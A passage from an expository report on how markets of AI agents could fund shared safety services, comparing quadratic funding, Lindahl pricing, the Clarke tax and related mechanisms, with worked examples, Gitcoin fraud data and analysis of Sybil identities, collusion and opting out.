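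Those 33 credits are less than the 40 that the agents would have given without a match. Quadratic funding therefore raises almost no money from selfish agents, but the sponsor learns from their contributions how much they value the service. A sponsor who already knew that the service deserved 3,000 credits could just pay for it. The rule is more useful when dozens of monitors, auditors and incident databases are competing for money and the sponsor can't tell which ones are worth having.

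The fixed service would need only 0.3 credits from each of the 100 agents, since 100² × 0.3 = 3,000. An agent that withdrew would save 0.3 credits and lose a service worth 70. But it is still an equilibrium for no agent to pay, because a lone contributor gets no match. Seven agents could also secure the full 3,000 credits by giving about 61 each while the other 93 gave nothing. Buterin and colleagues suggest adding an assurance contract for projects like this.

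### Who could supply the match

*Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) points out that the match has one term for each pair of contributors. If 100 agents give 1 credit each, the match is 9,900 credits. If 1,000 agents do so, it is 999,000.

Buterin and colleagues initially assume that a tax covers the cost of the match. Without a central authority, a levy on everyone who enters a market could replace the tax, but agents that expect to pay for part of the match will contribute less. If each of the 100 agents had to cover a hundredth of it, total funding would settle at about 1,508 credits, half the efficient amount. The population would still get 94 percent of the possible gain, because the first credits do the most good.

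A donor with a limited budget can pay a fraction α of the full match. Suppose α is one-tenth. The agents give about 34 credits and the donor pays 296. The service gets 330, enough for about 60 percent of the possible gain. If the donor had given the 296 credits directly, the agents would have added nothing, so the matching rule brings in only 34 extra credits.

A marketplace could also fund the match with trading fees. If the 100 agents traded 300,000 credits' worth of goods, a 1 percent fee would cover it. A network with its own currency could issue new tokens, which would dilute the value of existing holdings. Holders would then pay for the match without anyone having to collect money from them, but they could sell their tokens and leave.

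An endowment avoids all of these charges once somebody has provided the capital. Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026) describes one with over 75,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, worth more than $220 million. The money went unclaimed after the recovery from a 2016 hack. The fund locks up most of it to help run the network and spends the return, an estimated $8 million a year, on Ethereum's security. At that rate of return, an endowment would need about a million credits to supply 2,967 credits a month.

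### One agent posing as many

The rule rewards the number of contributors, so an agent can profit by pretending to be several. A Sybil identity is one of several false identities controlled by the same party. If an agent splits a contribution of c credits equally among k identities, each gives c/k, and the project receives

(k × √(c/k))² = kc

An agent could register a worthless service of its own and give it 1 credit, split evenly across 3,000 identities. The rule would award the service 3,000 credits, 2,999 of them from the match. A minimum contribution of 1 credit would not prevent this, because 55 identities giving 1 credit each would entitle the service to 3,025 credits, including the agent's own 55.

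Scaling down the match makes fraud less profitable but doesn't stop it. In an example from Buterin and colleagues, α is one-tenth and a fraudster posing as 20 people gives x dollars under each name. They calculate that the fraudster doubles its money and that any such fraud needs at least ten identities to break even. Their calculation omits the part of their formula that passes on 90 percent of the contributions without a match. With that part included, the fraudster gets back 58x for the 20x it paid, and two identities are enough to profit.

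Charging for each identity is a weak defence too. If there were no limit on what one project could receive, two identities could each give about 1,484 credits to their owner's project and claim the entire match of 2,967. Each identity would have to cost half the match to make this unprofitable. But an honest agent with a = 20 gains only about 0.13 credits by contributing 0.13 instead of nothing, so a registration fee larger than that gain would keep it out unless it already needed the identity for something else.

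The same weakness affects quadratic voting, in which a voter's power is the square root of the tokens it holds. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) calculates what an attacker would have to spend to match the honest voters' power in several blockchain organisations. Matching them on the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap would cost $74,900 if the attacker spread the money across many wallets, about 1/4,000 of the cost under ordinary token voting. In a single wallet, the same sum would provide 0.4 percent of the necessary power.

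AI agents make false identities much easier to produce. A person posing as 55 donors has to give each a plausible history, but software can run 55 copies that trade, write and donate differently. Owocki (2026), in *AI Agents and Public Goods*, warns that agents could generate enough fake identities and track records to overwhelm funding systems that assume each participant is a different human.

Multiple identities distort spending even when nobody steals anything. Many principals will run several agents for ordinary business reasons. If each of the 100 principals contributed through two agents, the rule would fund 6,000 credits of protection instead of 3,000, and with ten agents each it would fund 30,000. The rule therefore has to count principals rather than agents, which requires a way to tell which agents belong to each principal.

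### Rings of projects

Separate owners can get the same result by backing one another. Suppose two agents each own a project and have 100 credits to give. If each gives everything to its own project, neither project receives a match. If each gives 50 credits to each project, each project receives (√50 + √50)² = 200. A ring of m projects multiplies its owners' money by m, as m false identities would.

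The partners have a reason to cheat each other. If an agent accepts 50 credits from its partner but puts all 100 of its own into its own project, that project gets about 291 credits, while the partner's project gets 50.

Larger cartels are also unstable. Buterin and colleagues describe 100 people who each give $1,000 to a sham project and divide the proceeds equally, with α again at one-tenth. Under the full formula, each member gets back $10,900. A member who gives nothing still gets $10,692, saving $1,000 while losing only $208 of the payout. If enough members notice this, the cartel collapses.

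AI agents may be better than humans at holding a cartel together. If one principal owns all the members, they have no reason to cheat each other. If they have different principals, a smart contract could check each contribution and pay only the members that gave, using the same technology as an honest assurance contract.

Outsiders can also buy support. Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, found projects that promised free tokens to their donors. Public payment records make such bribes easier because the project can see who donated. Encryption can hide donors' identities, but *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* reports that the leading encrypted system is still too hard to use for very large groups.

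### False donors on Gitcoin

Gitcoin began its quadratic funding rounds in 2019 and has the longest record of real use. By the end of its fifteenth round in 2022, it had distributed $69 million, including almost $4.4 million to 1,495 projects in that round.

The match always fell far short of what the full quadratic funding rule required. Pasquini studied two rounds from late 2020, which lasted 19 and 16 days. The main categories reached their matching limits in less than four days, some on the second day. After that, projects competed for a fixed sum, so a donation to one reduced the match for the others. When sponsors unexpectedly enlarged the pool by 25 percent, donors did not give more.

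In practice, donors have covered much more than 1 percent of the cost. According to Gitcoin, donors in its ninth round gave over $1.3 million, alongside $500,000 in matching funds. Gitcoin's *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) lists $95,278 in donations and $600,000 in matching funds for a 2025 round. Some of this giving was generosity, but some donors were hoping for free tokens, and some were fake accounts.

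Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report* gives the share of activity that its fraud team attributed to false accounts and excluded from the match.

| Round | Donors | Share of donors excluded | Share of donations excluded | Share of donated money excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 16,597 | 5.1% | 6.6% | – |
| 12 | 27,260 | 29.7% | 23.8% | 22.1% |
| 13 | 16,651 | 12.4% | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| 14 | 44,736 | 35.9% | 28.0% | 19.4% |
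| 15 | 39,758 | 23.1% | 33.5% | 17.2% |

These figures depend on how aggressively the team searched, so they don't measure fraud exactly. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* estimates that about 9,900 accounts were fake in round 14, but the system flagged 16,073. Around 6,000 honest donors may therefore have lost their influence over the matching funds. Gitcoin had cut its spending on human reviewers from $17,050 to $3,000 that round, which the brief lists as one cause of the excess flags.

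Many of the false accounts in round 14 belonged to people who hoped the projects they supported would later hand out tokens. Their donations unintentionally diverted matching money, but other cases were deliberate. In round 15, investigators found a ring of 33 projects that stood to receive $250,000 in matching money.

Mutual support is harder to judge. In the rounds Pasquini studied, for every ten donations that project teams made to other projects, they received at least two from the teams they had supported. Some of these teams may have been trading donations, and others may have liked each other's software.

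Identity checks caught only part of the fraud. Gitcoin's Passport gave donors more weight if they had verified accounts with other services, but Gitcoin's *Insights from GR15 Identity analysis* found that 58 percent of the users excluded in round 15 had a Passport. Strict checks can also exclude more honest people than frauds. The round 14 brief gives the example of 100 would-be donors, 20 of them fake. If only 40 of the 100 complete any of the checks, at least 40 honest people are excluded.

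Investigations in round 14 saved about $80,000 in matching money and cost less than a tenth of that. Buterin and colleagues recommend auditing small groups that receive large matches and setting penalties well above the amount stolen, since many frauds will escape detection. An agent market could collect such penalties only from principals it could identify or from deposits made in advance.

### Discounts for donors who act alike

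Gitcoin later adopted a formula called connection-oriented cluster matching, which reduces the match for donors who support the same projects. Under this formula, a thousand false accounts backing one project count for much less than a thousand independent donors.

The discount also affects honest projects. Users pointed out that in the 2025 results, ABI Ninja received a match of $5,298 on $80 from 41 donors, while SuperUI received $356 on $250 from 79 donors. Another team recruited many people who were new to Gitcoin and came fifth by number of donors but 22nd by match. Gitcoin explained that the formula favours projects whose donors also support others. A useful but specialised service would do badly under this rule if its users cared about nothing else on the list.

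Several safeguards can reduce the same project's match. The security-tool maker Recon ranked fifth in donations in a late 2025 round but 28th in matching money. In Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), the organiser explained that only nine of Recon's donations, worth about $150, came from eligible donors, and four of those donors had supported no other project.

AI agents would make these discounts harder to apply fairly. Agents built on the same model may choose the same services even if they work for unrelated principals. A formula that treats similar behaviour as a sign of collusion would count them as nearly a single donor and reduce the match for a monitor that all of them needed. A fraudster could try to avoid the discount by instructing each of its copies to make a few small donations elsewhere. One user alleged that projects had used a similar tactic in the 2025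 round, sending money to verified accounts that donated almost all of it back and gave a little to other projects. Gitcoin said it was investigating.

### A round for shared security

The closest real case to a fund for shared safety infrastructure is a quadratic round that TheDAO Security Fund and the donation platform Giveth ran in April and May 2026. It funded services that protect Ethereum users, such as an emergency response team, threat investigators and tools that make wallets safer. EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026), an account by a media partner of Giveth, reports that 3,934 donors gave over $315,000 to 134 projects. TheDAO Security Fund supplied about 78 percent of the 637 ether used to match donations.

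The organisers changed the basic rule by discounting clusters of similar donors, limiting each project to 5 percent of the match and guaranteeing every eligible project a third of an ether. They also counted donations from recognised security experts four times as much in the calculation. The rules in Giveth's *Matching Eligibility for Donations* also denied a match to money that had already passed through a project.

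Each change addressed a weakness, but the efficiency proof no longer applies to the result. A 5 percent limit stops one fraud from taking the whole match, but it underfunds any service that deserves more. Extra weight for experts is sensible if ordinary donors can't tell a good monitor from a bad one, but somebody then has to decide who the experts are. The organisers could not force anyone to pay, but they had considerable power over who received the money. They rejected almost half of more than 250 applications before any donor could choose among them.

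### Paying for results afterwards

A donor who contributes before a monitor exists has to guess whether it will work. Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, instead rewards projects after they have shown their value. Selected voters called badgeholders decide how to divide the money. Over four rounds, Optimism distributed more than 71 million of its own tokens this way, according to dwddao and colleagues.

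The voters still struggled to measure what the projects had achieved. In the first round, the 24 voters could not express how much more useful one project was than another. By the third, they had too many projects to assess. The fourth relied more on numerical measures, which reduced the work but favoured projects whose benefits were easy to count. A fraud monitor would be hard to assess even in hindsight, because its main benefit is preventing fraud, and voters would have to estimate how much would have happened without it.

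Optimism also changed how it combined votes, from a quadratic rule to the mean and then to versions of the median. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, found ways to manipulate all three. Under the quadratic rule, two voters with different favourites can each increase their power by about 41 percent if they both split their votes between the two projects. Under the median, a single hostile vote can sharply lower a project's result. If four voters give a project 0 and four give it 100, the median and the mean are both 50. One more vote of 0 reduces the median to 0 but the mean only to about 44.

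In simulations with 133 voters and 374 projects, Yu and colleagues found that the quadratic rule was by far the most resistant. When projects colluded, the distortion score was about 0.25 for the quadratic rule and over 9,000 for the mean and median rules. But the attacks weren't equivalent, because honest voters kept their votes in the quadratic case, while the formulas for the mean and median reduced almost every vote outside the colluding group to nearly nothing. The simulations also assumed that nobody could vote through several wallets, so they provide little evidence of how the rule would work among agents that can copy themselves.

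### AI models as judges

Deep Funding, a project that Vitalik Buterin started with $250,000, uses AI models to estimate how much credit each piece of software deserves for the success of others. Owocki describes a network of more than 40,000 links between Ethereum projects and the software they depend on. Competing models assign a weight to each link, and a human jury checks a random sample. The builders of the models that come closest to the jury's judgements win prizes. Of the original budget, $170,000 was for the software projects and $80,000 for these prizes.

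False donors can't influence this system, because it doesn't count donations. But applicants can try to please the models instead of doing useful work, as Buterin has warned. The jury also has to be competent and honest, and it can check only a small part of the network. In a late 2025 trial, Gitcoin collected about 500 evaluations of 98 software repositories from 50 people. A jury for shared safety services would also face the risk that the models have the same blind spots as the agents those services are meant to monitor.

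Giveth's *Causes QF Round Results & Wrap‑up* (2025) describes a simpler use of AI. Donors give to a bundle of 5 to 50 projects, and an AI agent periodically divides the money among those it considers most active and useful. This saves donors time, but one agent's mistakes can affect every project in the bundle.

In these trials, people and organisations supply the money and AI models help to divide it. *Practice makes perfect*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that agents already trade and buy services but do not yet fund public goods, so nobody knows whether they would contribute the small, calculated amounts that quadratic funding assumes. If all 100 agents each gave an equal share of 30 credits by default, as many of the models did in Huynh and colleagues' games, the full rule would give the adjustable service 300,000 credits, a hundred times the efficient amount. A limit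 on the match would protect the sponsor's budget, but equal contributions would not show which agents valued the service most.

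## Lindahl pricing and mechanisms that reveal what agents value

Quadratic funding can lead selfish agents to choose the efficient amount of a service, but a sponsor has to pay for nearly all of it. Under Lindahl pricing, the agents cover the whole cost themselves. Each agent pays its own price per unit, and the organiser sets the prices so that every agent wants the same amount. To set these prices, the organiser has to know how much each agent values the service, but an agent can lower its price by understating that value.

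### A personal price for each agent

The economist Erik Lindahl proposed the idea in 1919. *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms* (Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker, 2012) describes his procedure for a service that costs c per unit. The organiser charges each participant a share of c for every unit, and the shares add up to c. Each participant then asks for the amount it wants at its own price. If they all ask for the same amount, the prices and the amount form a Lindahl equilibrium.

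In the example of 100 agents, suppose an agent pays p credits for each credit of total spending on the adjustable service. It wants the amount G that maximises its benefit minus its bill:

aᵢ ln G − pG, which is highest at G = aᵢ/p

Each of the 100 agents asks for total spending of 3,000 credits if its price is aᵢ/3,000. A low-stakes agent (a = 20) then pays 0.0067 credits per credit of spending, or 20 in total, and a high-stakes agent (a = 40) pays 0.0133, or 40 in total. Together the payments cover the full 3,000 credits.

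The amount is efficient because the agents' marginal benefits add up to the cost of one more credit of spending, as the Samuelson condition requires. Each agent asks for more until its marginal benefit falls to its price, and the prices add up to that cost.

Equal payments of 30 credits would fund the same service, but they could leave some agents worse off. Raising total spending from 40 credits to 3,000 is worth about 22 credits to an agent with a = 5. The agent would lose about 8 credits by paying an equal share, but gain about 17 by paying its Lindahl price.

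### Dividing a budget among several services

Lindahl prices are harder to calculate when agents split a budget among several services. In *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, Kroer and Peters (2026) study a version of this problem in which each agent has a fixed sum to spend and its benefit from a service is proportional to the money spent on it. Their methods divide a budget but do not determine how large it should be.

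If the services can absorb any amount of money, a simple procedure finds the equilibrium. The organiser starts by giving some money to every service. Each agent then divides its own money in proportion to the benefit it currently gets from each service. These contributions add up to a new division of the budget, and the agents repeat the process.

Suppose the 100 agents have 30 credits each to divide between a fraud monitor and an incident database. Half of them benefit only from the monitor. The other half get three times as much benefit from a credit spent on the database as from one spent on the monitor. If each service starts with 1,500 credits, the monitor's budget rises to 1,875, then to 2,036 and 2,120, and eventually settles at 2,250. The agents that use both services end up giving 15 credits to each, and the others give all 30 to the monitor.

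This division also maximises the product of the agents' benefits. Kroer and Peters show that after t rounds, the budget-weighted sum of the logarithms of those benefits is within B ln(m)/t of its maximum, where B is the total budget and m is the number of services.

Maximising the product no longer gives a Lindahl equilibrium when a service can use only a limited amount of money. In one of their examples, three agents have 2 credits each. Two of them benefit from a shared project that can use at most 3 credits, and each also benefits from a project of its own. The third benefits only from a different project. Maximising the product gives 3 credits to the shared project and 3 to the third agent's project, which is more than the 2 credits that agent contributed. The other two would do better to pool their 4 credits, fund the shared project fully and put half a credit into each of their individual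 projects.

In 2016, Fain, Goel and Munagala asked in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* whether Lindahl equilibria with such caps could be computed efficiently. Kroer and Peters found a method that does this to any desired accuracy. In their tests on data from real city budget votes, the slowest case, a Warsaw vote with 14,897 voters and 134 projects, took 822 seconds. An agent market could therefore recalculate its prices every day.

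Caps can also leave the prices undetermined. Suppose two agents both want a monitor that can use at most 1 credit, and each would spend the rest of its money on a service of its own. Any split of the monitor's cost is then a Lindahl equilibrium, even if one agent pays all of it. In this symmetrical case, the method splits the cost evenly.

### The reward for understating

If the organiser of the adjustable service asks each agent for its value of a and charges it accordingly, a high-stakes agent that reports 20 instead of 40 cuts its bill by 20 credits. Total spending falls from 3,000 to 2,980 credits, so the agent loses protection worth 40 × ln(3,000/2,980), or about 0.27 credits. With 1,000 agents, it would save the same 20 credits and lose protection worth only about 0.03 credits.

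Reporting zero is even more profitable. Each agent pays the value it reports, and total spending equals the sum of the reports. The scheme therefore works like voluntary contributions, and selfish agents would spend 40 credits in total, as they would without prices.

High-stakes agents could profit from understating even if they all did it. If all 50 reported 20, spending would fall to 2,000 credits. Each high-stakes agent would save 20 credits and lose about 16 credits' worth of protection. Each low-stakes agent would save nothing and lose about 8 credits' worth.

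False reports can also distort how agents divide a fixed budget. Fain and colleagues describe a case where one agent prefers the first of two projects, another prefers the second, and everyone else is indifferent. If the two report honestly, the budget can be split evenly. But if the first agent claims to get no benefit from the second project, the whole budget goes to its favourite, however many indifferent agents there are. An agent needs to know the others' preferences very precisely to exploit this. Fain and colleagues propose a partly random rule for large groups that limits how much any agent can expect to gain by lying.

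### The Clarke tax

The Clarke tax makes honesty the best policy by charging each agent for the effect of its report on the others. Vickrey, Clarke and Groves developed this type of rule independently. Healy (2005), in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*, describes a version for services of adjustable size. Each agent reports how much it would value every possible amount of the service. The organiser chooses the amount with the highest total reported value after costs. Each agent pays an equal share of the cost, plus a tax:

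tax = (others' net benefit at the amount best for them) − (others' net benefit at the chosen amount)

The others' net benefit is the value they report minus their shares of the cost. An agent can't influence the first term, because it depends only on the others' reports. The second term makes the agent consider the others' benefits as well as its own. The agent therefore does best when the organiser maximises the total net benefit, which requires the agent to report honestly. This holds whatever the others report, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

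In the example, an honest high-stakes agent pays 30.02 credits, an equal share of 30 plus a tax of about 0.02. If it reported a = 20, its bill would fall by 0.20 credits, but it would lose protection worth 0.27 credits. It would therefore be 0.07 credits worse off for lying, whereas the same lie gained it almost 20 credits under Lindahl pricing.

The tax creates a surplus that the organiser cannot simply return. Suppose three agents are considering a project that costs 90 credits, or 30 each, and they value it at 10, 20 and 80. The total value is 110, so the project goes ahead. It leaves the first two agents 30 credits worse off between them, and they would have rejected it without the third agent's report. The third agent therefore pays a tax of 30 credits as well as its share, and the organiser collects 120 credits, 30 more than the project costs.

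If the organiser divided the 30-credit surplus equally among the agents, they would again have a reason to lie. The first agent could raise its refund from 10 credits to 13 by reporting a value of 1 instead of 10, because the third agent's tax would rise to 39. To keep the agents honest, the organiser has to destroy the surplus or give it to somebody outside the group. The surplus is usually smaller when no single agent has much influence. The 100 agents in the example would together pay only about 1.7 credits in tax.

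Collusion is a more serious problem for AI agents. Suppose a principal wants the population to buy a useless monitor for 3,000 credits. If the principal had one agent, that agent would have to claim a value of just over 3,000 and would pay the full 3,000 in share and tax. If it had two agents that each claimed a value of 3,000, neither would change the decision on its own, so neither would pay any tax. The principal would pay 60 credits for their two shares, and the other 98 agents would pay the remaining 2,940. If the principal also owned the company selling the monitor, it would collect the whole price.

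### Balanced budgets with the Groves-Ledyard and Walker rules

In 1977, Theodore Groves and John Ledyard proposed a rule whose budget always balances. Each agent i sends a number mᵢ, its proposed addition to total spending, which can be negative. Total spending Y is the sum of these numbers. Chen and Plott (1996), in *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, and Healy both tested the rule. With n agents and a cost of 1 credit per unit, the payment is

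Y/n + (γ/2) × [((n − 1)/n) × (mᵢ − μᵢ)² − σᵢ²]

Here μᵢ is the average of the other agents' messages and σᵢ² is their variance. An agent pays an equal share of the cost, plus a penalty if its message is far from the others' average. It gets a rebate if the others disagree, and its own message cannot affect that rebate. The penalties and rebates cancel out across the group. The organiser chooses γ, which sets the size of the penalty.

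If an agent wants more of the service than an equal share would justify, it raises its message until the growing penalty outweighs the benefit. With γ = 0.001 in the example, the low-stakes agents send 26.7 in equilibrium and the high-stakes agents send 33.3. The messages add up to 3,000, the efficient total. Since all the messages are equally far from the average, the penalties and rebates cancel for each agent, and every agent pays 30 credits.

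Mark Walker's 1981 rule produces Lindahl payments instead. The agents form a circle and again send numbers that add up to total spending. As Van Essen and colleagues present it, with a unit cost of 1 credit, agent i pays

(1/n + mᵢ₊₂ − mᵢ₊₁) × Y

The part in brackets is the agent's price, which depends only on the messages of the next two agents in the circle. An agent cannot lower its price by sending a false message, so it does best to choose the message that brings the total to the amount it wants at that price. In equilibrium, all agents want the same amount. Low-stakes agents pay 20 credits and high-stakes agents pay 40.

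But an agent can change its neighbours' prices. In the example, an agent that raised its message by 1 credit would cut the bill of the agent before it by about 3,000 credits and raise the bill of the agent two places before it by about the same amount. The agent itself would gain or lose almost nothing. A principal that owned two neighbouring agents could therefore use one to cut the other's bill.

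In *Local public good provisioning in networks*, Sharma and Teneketzis (2012) designed a related rule for networks in which each user's actions affect only some of the others, as when mobile phone signals interfere. An agent market could have a similar structure if a monitor protected one cluster of trading partners. The rule balances the budget even out of equilibrium, provided that each user's actions affect at least three users, including itself. But the model assumes that the network and the users' preferences stay fixed, whereas agents in a market often change partners.

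### Finding the equilibrium step by step

Under the Clarke tax, an agent can decide what to report without predicting what the others will report. The Groves-Ledyard and Walker rules are efficient only in Nash equilibrium, so agents have to predict each other's messages or learn them over several rounds.

Agents can learn in a simple way by choosing the best reply to what the others did in the last round, but under Walker's rule this makes errors grow. Suppose the total in the example is 1 credit too high because every agent's message is 0.01 too high. Each agent cuts its own message by 1 credit to correct the whole error, so the total falls by 100 credits and ends up 99 too low. In the next round, every agent adds 99 credits, and the total ends up 9,801 too high.

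Under the Groves-Ledyard rule, the penalty γ determines whether agents that adjust this way converge on the efficient amount, and how fast. Near that amount, they close about a third of the gap each round with γ = 0.001. With γ = 0.0001, they overshoot by more than twice the original gap, and the errors grow. With γ = 1, they stay so near the average that they close only about 0.03 percent of the gap per round. The organiser therefore needs a rough idea of the agents' values to choose a suitable penalty, although the rule is meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

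### What happened when people used these rules

Chen and Plott tested the Groves-Ledyard rule on groups of five students at the California Institute of Technology. Each group played 25 or 26 paid rounds with the penalty parameter γ set to 1, and 25 with it set to 100. Half of the groups played the high-penalty rounds first. The students had very different preferences, and one in each group was worse off with any amount of the public good.

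The groups achieved 91.1 percent of the possible gain with the low penalty and 97.7 percent with the high one. Students chose their exact equilibrium message 38 percent of the time with the low penalty and 80 percent with the high one. When the penalty was low, students often earned almost the same amount from several messages, so they had little reason to find the best one.

Healy compared five rules using 20 groups of five students, four groups per rule. Each group played 50 rounds, and the students did not know each other's preferences. The efficient amount was 4.81 units.

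| Rule | Amount predicted in equilibrium | What the groups did |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contributions | 1 | Came close to the equilibrium |
| Equal cost shares, no penalty | 6 | Did not settle |
| Groves-Ledyard, γ = 100 | 4.81 | Came close to the equilibrium |
| Walker | 4.81 | Did not settle |
| Clarke tax | 4.81 | Reported honestly in 54% of decisions |

The Clarke tax was the most efficient of the five, even though almost half of the reports were false. Most of the false reports were close to reports that would have led to the same amount, and therefore the same payoff, as a truthful one. Under Walker's rule, students often finished with less than they started with. A simple model predicted most of these results. In it, each student made the best reply to the others' average message over the previous five rounds.

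Healy's experiment favored the Clarke tax because, with the preferences he chose, honest reports would have wasted less than 1 percent of the possible gain. With other preferences, the waste could be larger. Three of the twenty students who used the rule never reported honestly, although honesty was always a best choice.

Van Essen and colleagues tested whether newer rules could produce Lindahl payments without Walker's instability. Under rules designed by Kim and Chen, each participant also predicts the total amount and pays a penalty if the prediction is wrong. Nine groups of three students used each rule for 40 rounds. Each group could gain at most 243 experimental dollars per round.

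| Last ten rounds | Walker | Kim | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain from the public good | 100 | 186 | 189 |
| Average budget surplus or deficit | 0 | 43 | 947 |
| Participants left worse off by taking part | 28% | 6% | 43% |

Chen's rule kept students' requests closest to the equilibrium, but it did so with payments so large that the average surplus or deficit was almost four times the best possible gain. Kim's rule produced nearly the same benefit with much smaller imbalances. A fund using Kim's rule would still need a reserve to cover its deficits while the agents were learning.

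### What AI agents would change

All of these experiments used people, and AI agents could avoid some of the difficulties people had. An agent could submit a complete schedule of what each level of protection is worth to its principal, and a program could immediately calculate how much protection to fund and what each agent pays. This suits the Clarke tax, under which an honest schedule is always a best choice. People learning by trial and error may never notice this, but an agent could check the proof or follow an instruction to report honestly.

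The same shortcut would reward misreporting under Walker's rule. If a program collected the agents' schedules and calculated the equilibrium messages for them, each agent would pay the Lindahl price for the value it had reported, and a high-stakes agent that reported 20 would again save 20 credits. The agents would therefore have to send the messages themselves and learn from the results. Software could play thousands of rounds in the two hours that some of Healy's groups needed for 50, but under an unstable rule the messages would only move away from equilibrium faster.

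Agents that plan ahead could also manipulate the learning process. Garg, Goel and Plaut (2018) point out in *Markets for Public Decision-making* that even the Groves-Ledyard rule can be manipulated by a participant that considers how its current message will affect future prices and other participants' behaviour. A student might not attempt this, but an AI agent could simulate the other agents before sending each message, especially if they all ran on the same model.

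Other agents may pay a habitual amount without calculating, as many did in Huynh and colleagues' games. In the example, the Groves-Ledyard rule could still produce the efficient total of 3,000 credits if every agent proposed an equal share of 30 out of habit. The Clarke tax is more vulnerable to such habits, because the organiser treats every report as genuine. If the low-stakes agents all reported a = 40 by default, spending would rise to 4,000 credits, and the population would lose about 137 credits compared with honest reports.

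An agent also needs to know what the service is worth to its principal. Few principals could say how much they would pay to reduce their risk of fraud from 2 percent to 1 percent. The Clarke tax removes the reward for lying about that amount, but it doesn't help the principal work it out.

The organiser might instead estimate each agent's stakes from records of, for example, the payments it handles and its past losses. These estimates would not have to be very accurate. If the organiser overestimated every agent's value by 10 percent, it would spend 3,300 credits instead of 3,000, and the population would lose only about 14 credits out of a possible gain of almost 10,000. Errors about individual agents would matter more to their principals. A principal whose agent had a = 20 would pay twice as much if the organiser estimated a as 40.

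Inspecting the agent itself would be less reliable. A principal could write a false value into the agent's instructions, and an auditor might then confirm only that the agent reports the value it was given. Transaction records are harder to falsify because trading partners have copies. To pay less, a principal would have to hide some of its trade. Dividing the business among several agents would not reduce its bill, since two agents with a = 20 together pay as much as one with a = 40.

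## Opting out: why agents may refuse to join, and whether readable commitments help

Lindahl prices, the Clarke tax and similar rules determine what each agent pays once it has joined, but they give it no reason to join. An agent that refuses pays nothing and still benefits from a safer market. In the example of 100 agents, refusing is almost always the better choice. Agents that could read one another's code could each promise to pay only if all the others do. Full funding would then be an equilibrium, but so would paying nothing, and agents may try to be the first to commit to refusing.

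### Joining first and paying second

*A voluntary participation game with a non-excludable public good* (Saijo and Yamato, 1999) adds a stage that earlier theories had left out, in which all the agents decide at the same time whether to join. Those that join then see who else did, choose how much of the public good to buy, and divide the cost. The others keep their money and still benefit from whatever the members buy.

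A funding rule passes Saijo and Yamato's test if no agent would gain by being the only one to stay out. The usual test is easier to pass, because it requires only that each agent be better off than it would be with no public good at all. Lindahl prices pass the usual test but fail Saijo and Yamato's.

*Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation* (Saijo and Yamato, 2010) gives an example with two agents that value Y units of a good at 2 ln Y and 3 ln Y credits. Each unit costs 1 credit. If both agents join, they buy 5 units at Lindahl prices, paying 2 and 3 credits respectively. If the first agent stays out, the second buys only 3 units, so the first saves 2 credits and loses benefits worth 1.02. If only the second stays out, it saves 3 credits and loses benefits worth 2.75, so it also gains by not joining.

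Changing the prices would not help. The organiser could charge the first agent at most 1.02 credits and the second at most 2.75 if both are to stay in. That would raise at most 3.77 credits, but the 5 units cost 5 credits.

### The theorem

The adjustable service has the same form as this example, with total spending of G credits worth aᵢ ln G to agent i. Under Lindahl pricing, each member pays aᵢ. If the other members pay S credits in total, an agent gains by joining only if

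aᵢ × ln((S + aᵢ)/S) ≥ aᵢ, which means aᵢ ≥ (e − 1)S ≈ 1.72S

An agent therefore joins only if it would pay at least 63 percent of the budget. Two agents cannot both pay that much, so in any group of two or more, at least one would rather stay out.

Saijo and Yamato found a similar pattern when agents divide their money between private spending and the public good in fixed proportions. In a group of ten identical agents, joining is worthwhile only if each would spend at least 97 percent of its money on the public good. In a group of 100, the threshold is 99.8 percent.

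Their most general theorem applies to many rules besides Lindahl pricing, whether or not those rules are efficient or fair. If the existing members do not pay more in total when another agent joins, each credit the newcomer pays adds at most one credit of spending. A newcomer that values each extra credit of spending at less than one credit therefore does better to stay out.

### Departures from the adjustable service

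In the running example, a high-stakes agent (a = 40) that leaves saves 40 credits. The remaining members cut spending from 3,000 credits to 2,960, so the agent loses protection worth about 0.54 credits. A low-stakes agent (a = 20) that leaves saves 20 credits and loses protection worth 0.13.

The loss from leaving grows as the membership shrinks, but it stays below the saving until only one agent is left.

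| Members before a high-stakes agent leaves | Total spending | Saving from leaving | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 agents | 3,000 | 40 | 0.54 |
| The 50 high-stakes agents | 2,000 | 40 | 0.81 |
| 10 high-stakes agents | 400 | 40 | 4.2 |
| 2 high-stakes agents | 80 | 40 | 27.7 |
| 1 high-stakes agent | 40 | 40 | The whole service |

The last high-stakes agent keeps paying because the service would end without it. No other agent joins, because a second high-stakes agent would pay 40 credits for extra protection worth 27.7. Spending is back at 40 credits, the same as without any mechanism, and now one agent pays all of it.

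The first departures do little harm to the population overall. When one high-stakes agent leaves, it gains about 39.5 credits and the other 99 together lose about 39.7. Most of the damage comes from later departures, which remove protection that is much more valuable.

The other pricing rules have the same problem. A high-stakes agent would save 30 credits by leaving the Groves-Ledyard scheme and 30.02 by avoiding the Clarke tax, but would lose only 0.54 in either case. If the organiser charged each agent no more than the agent would lose by staying out alone, it would collect about 34 credits towards a service costing 3,000. Quadratic funding raises almost the same sum from selfish agents because they, too, each pay only for the small difference they make.

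A very large principal might stay. A company that owned 48 of the 50 high-stakes agents would pay 1,920 credits, or 64 percent of the budget, so it would gain by joining even if everyone else had joined. The smaller principals would leave, and the company would pay for their protection.

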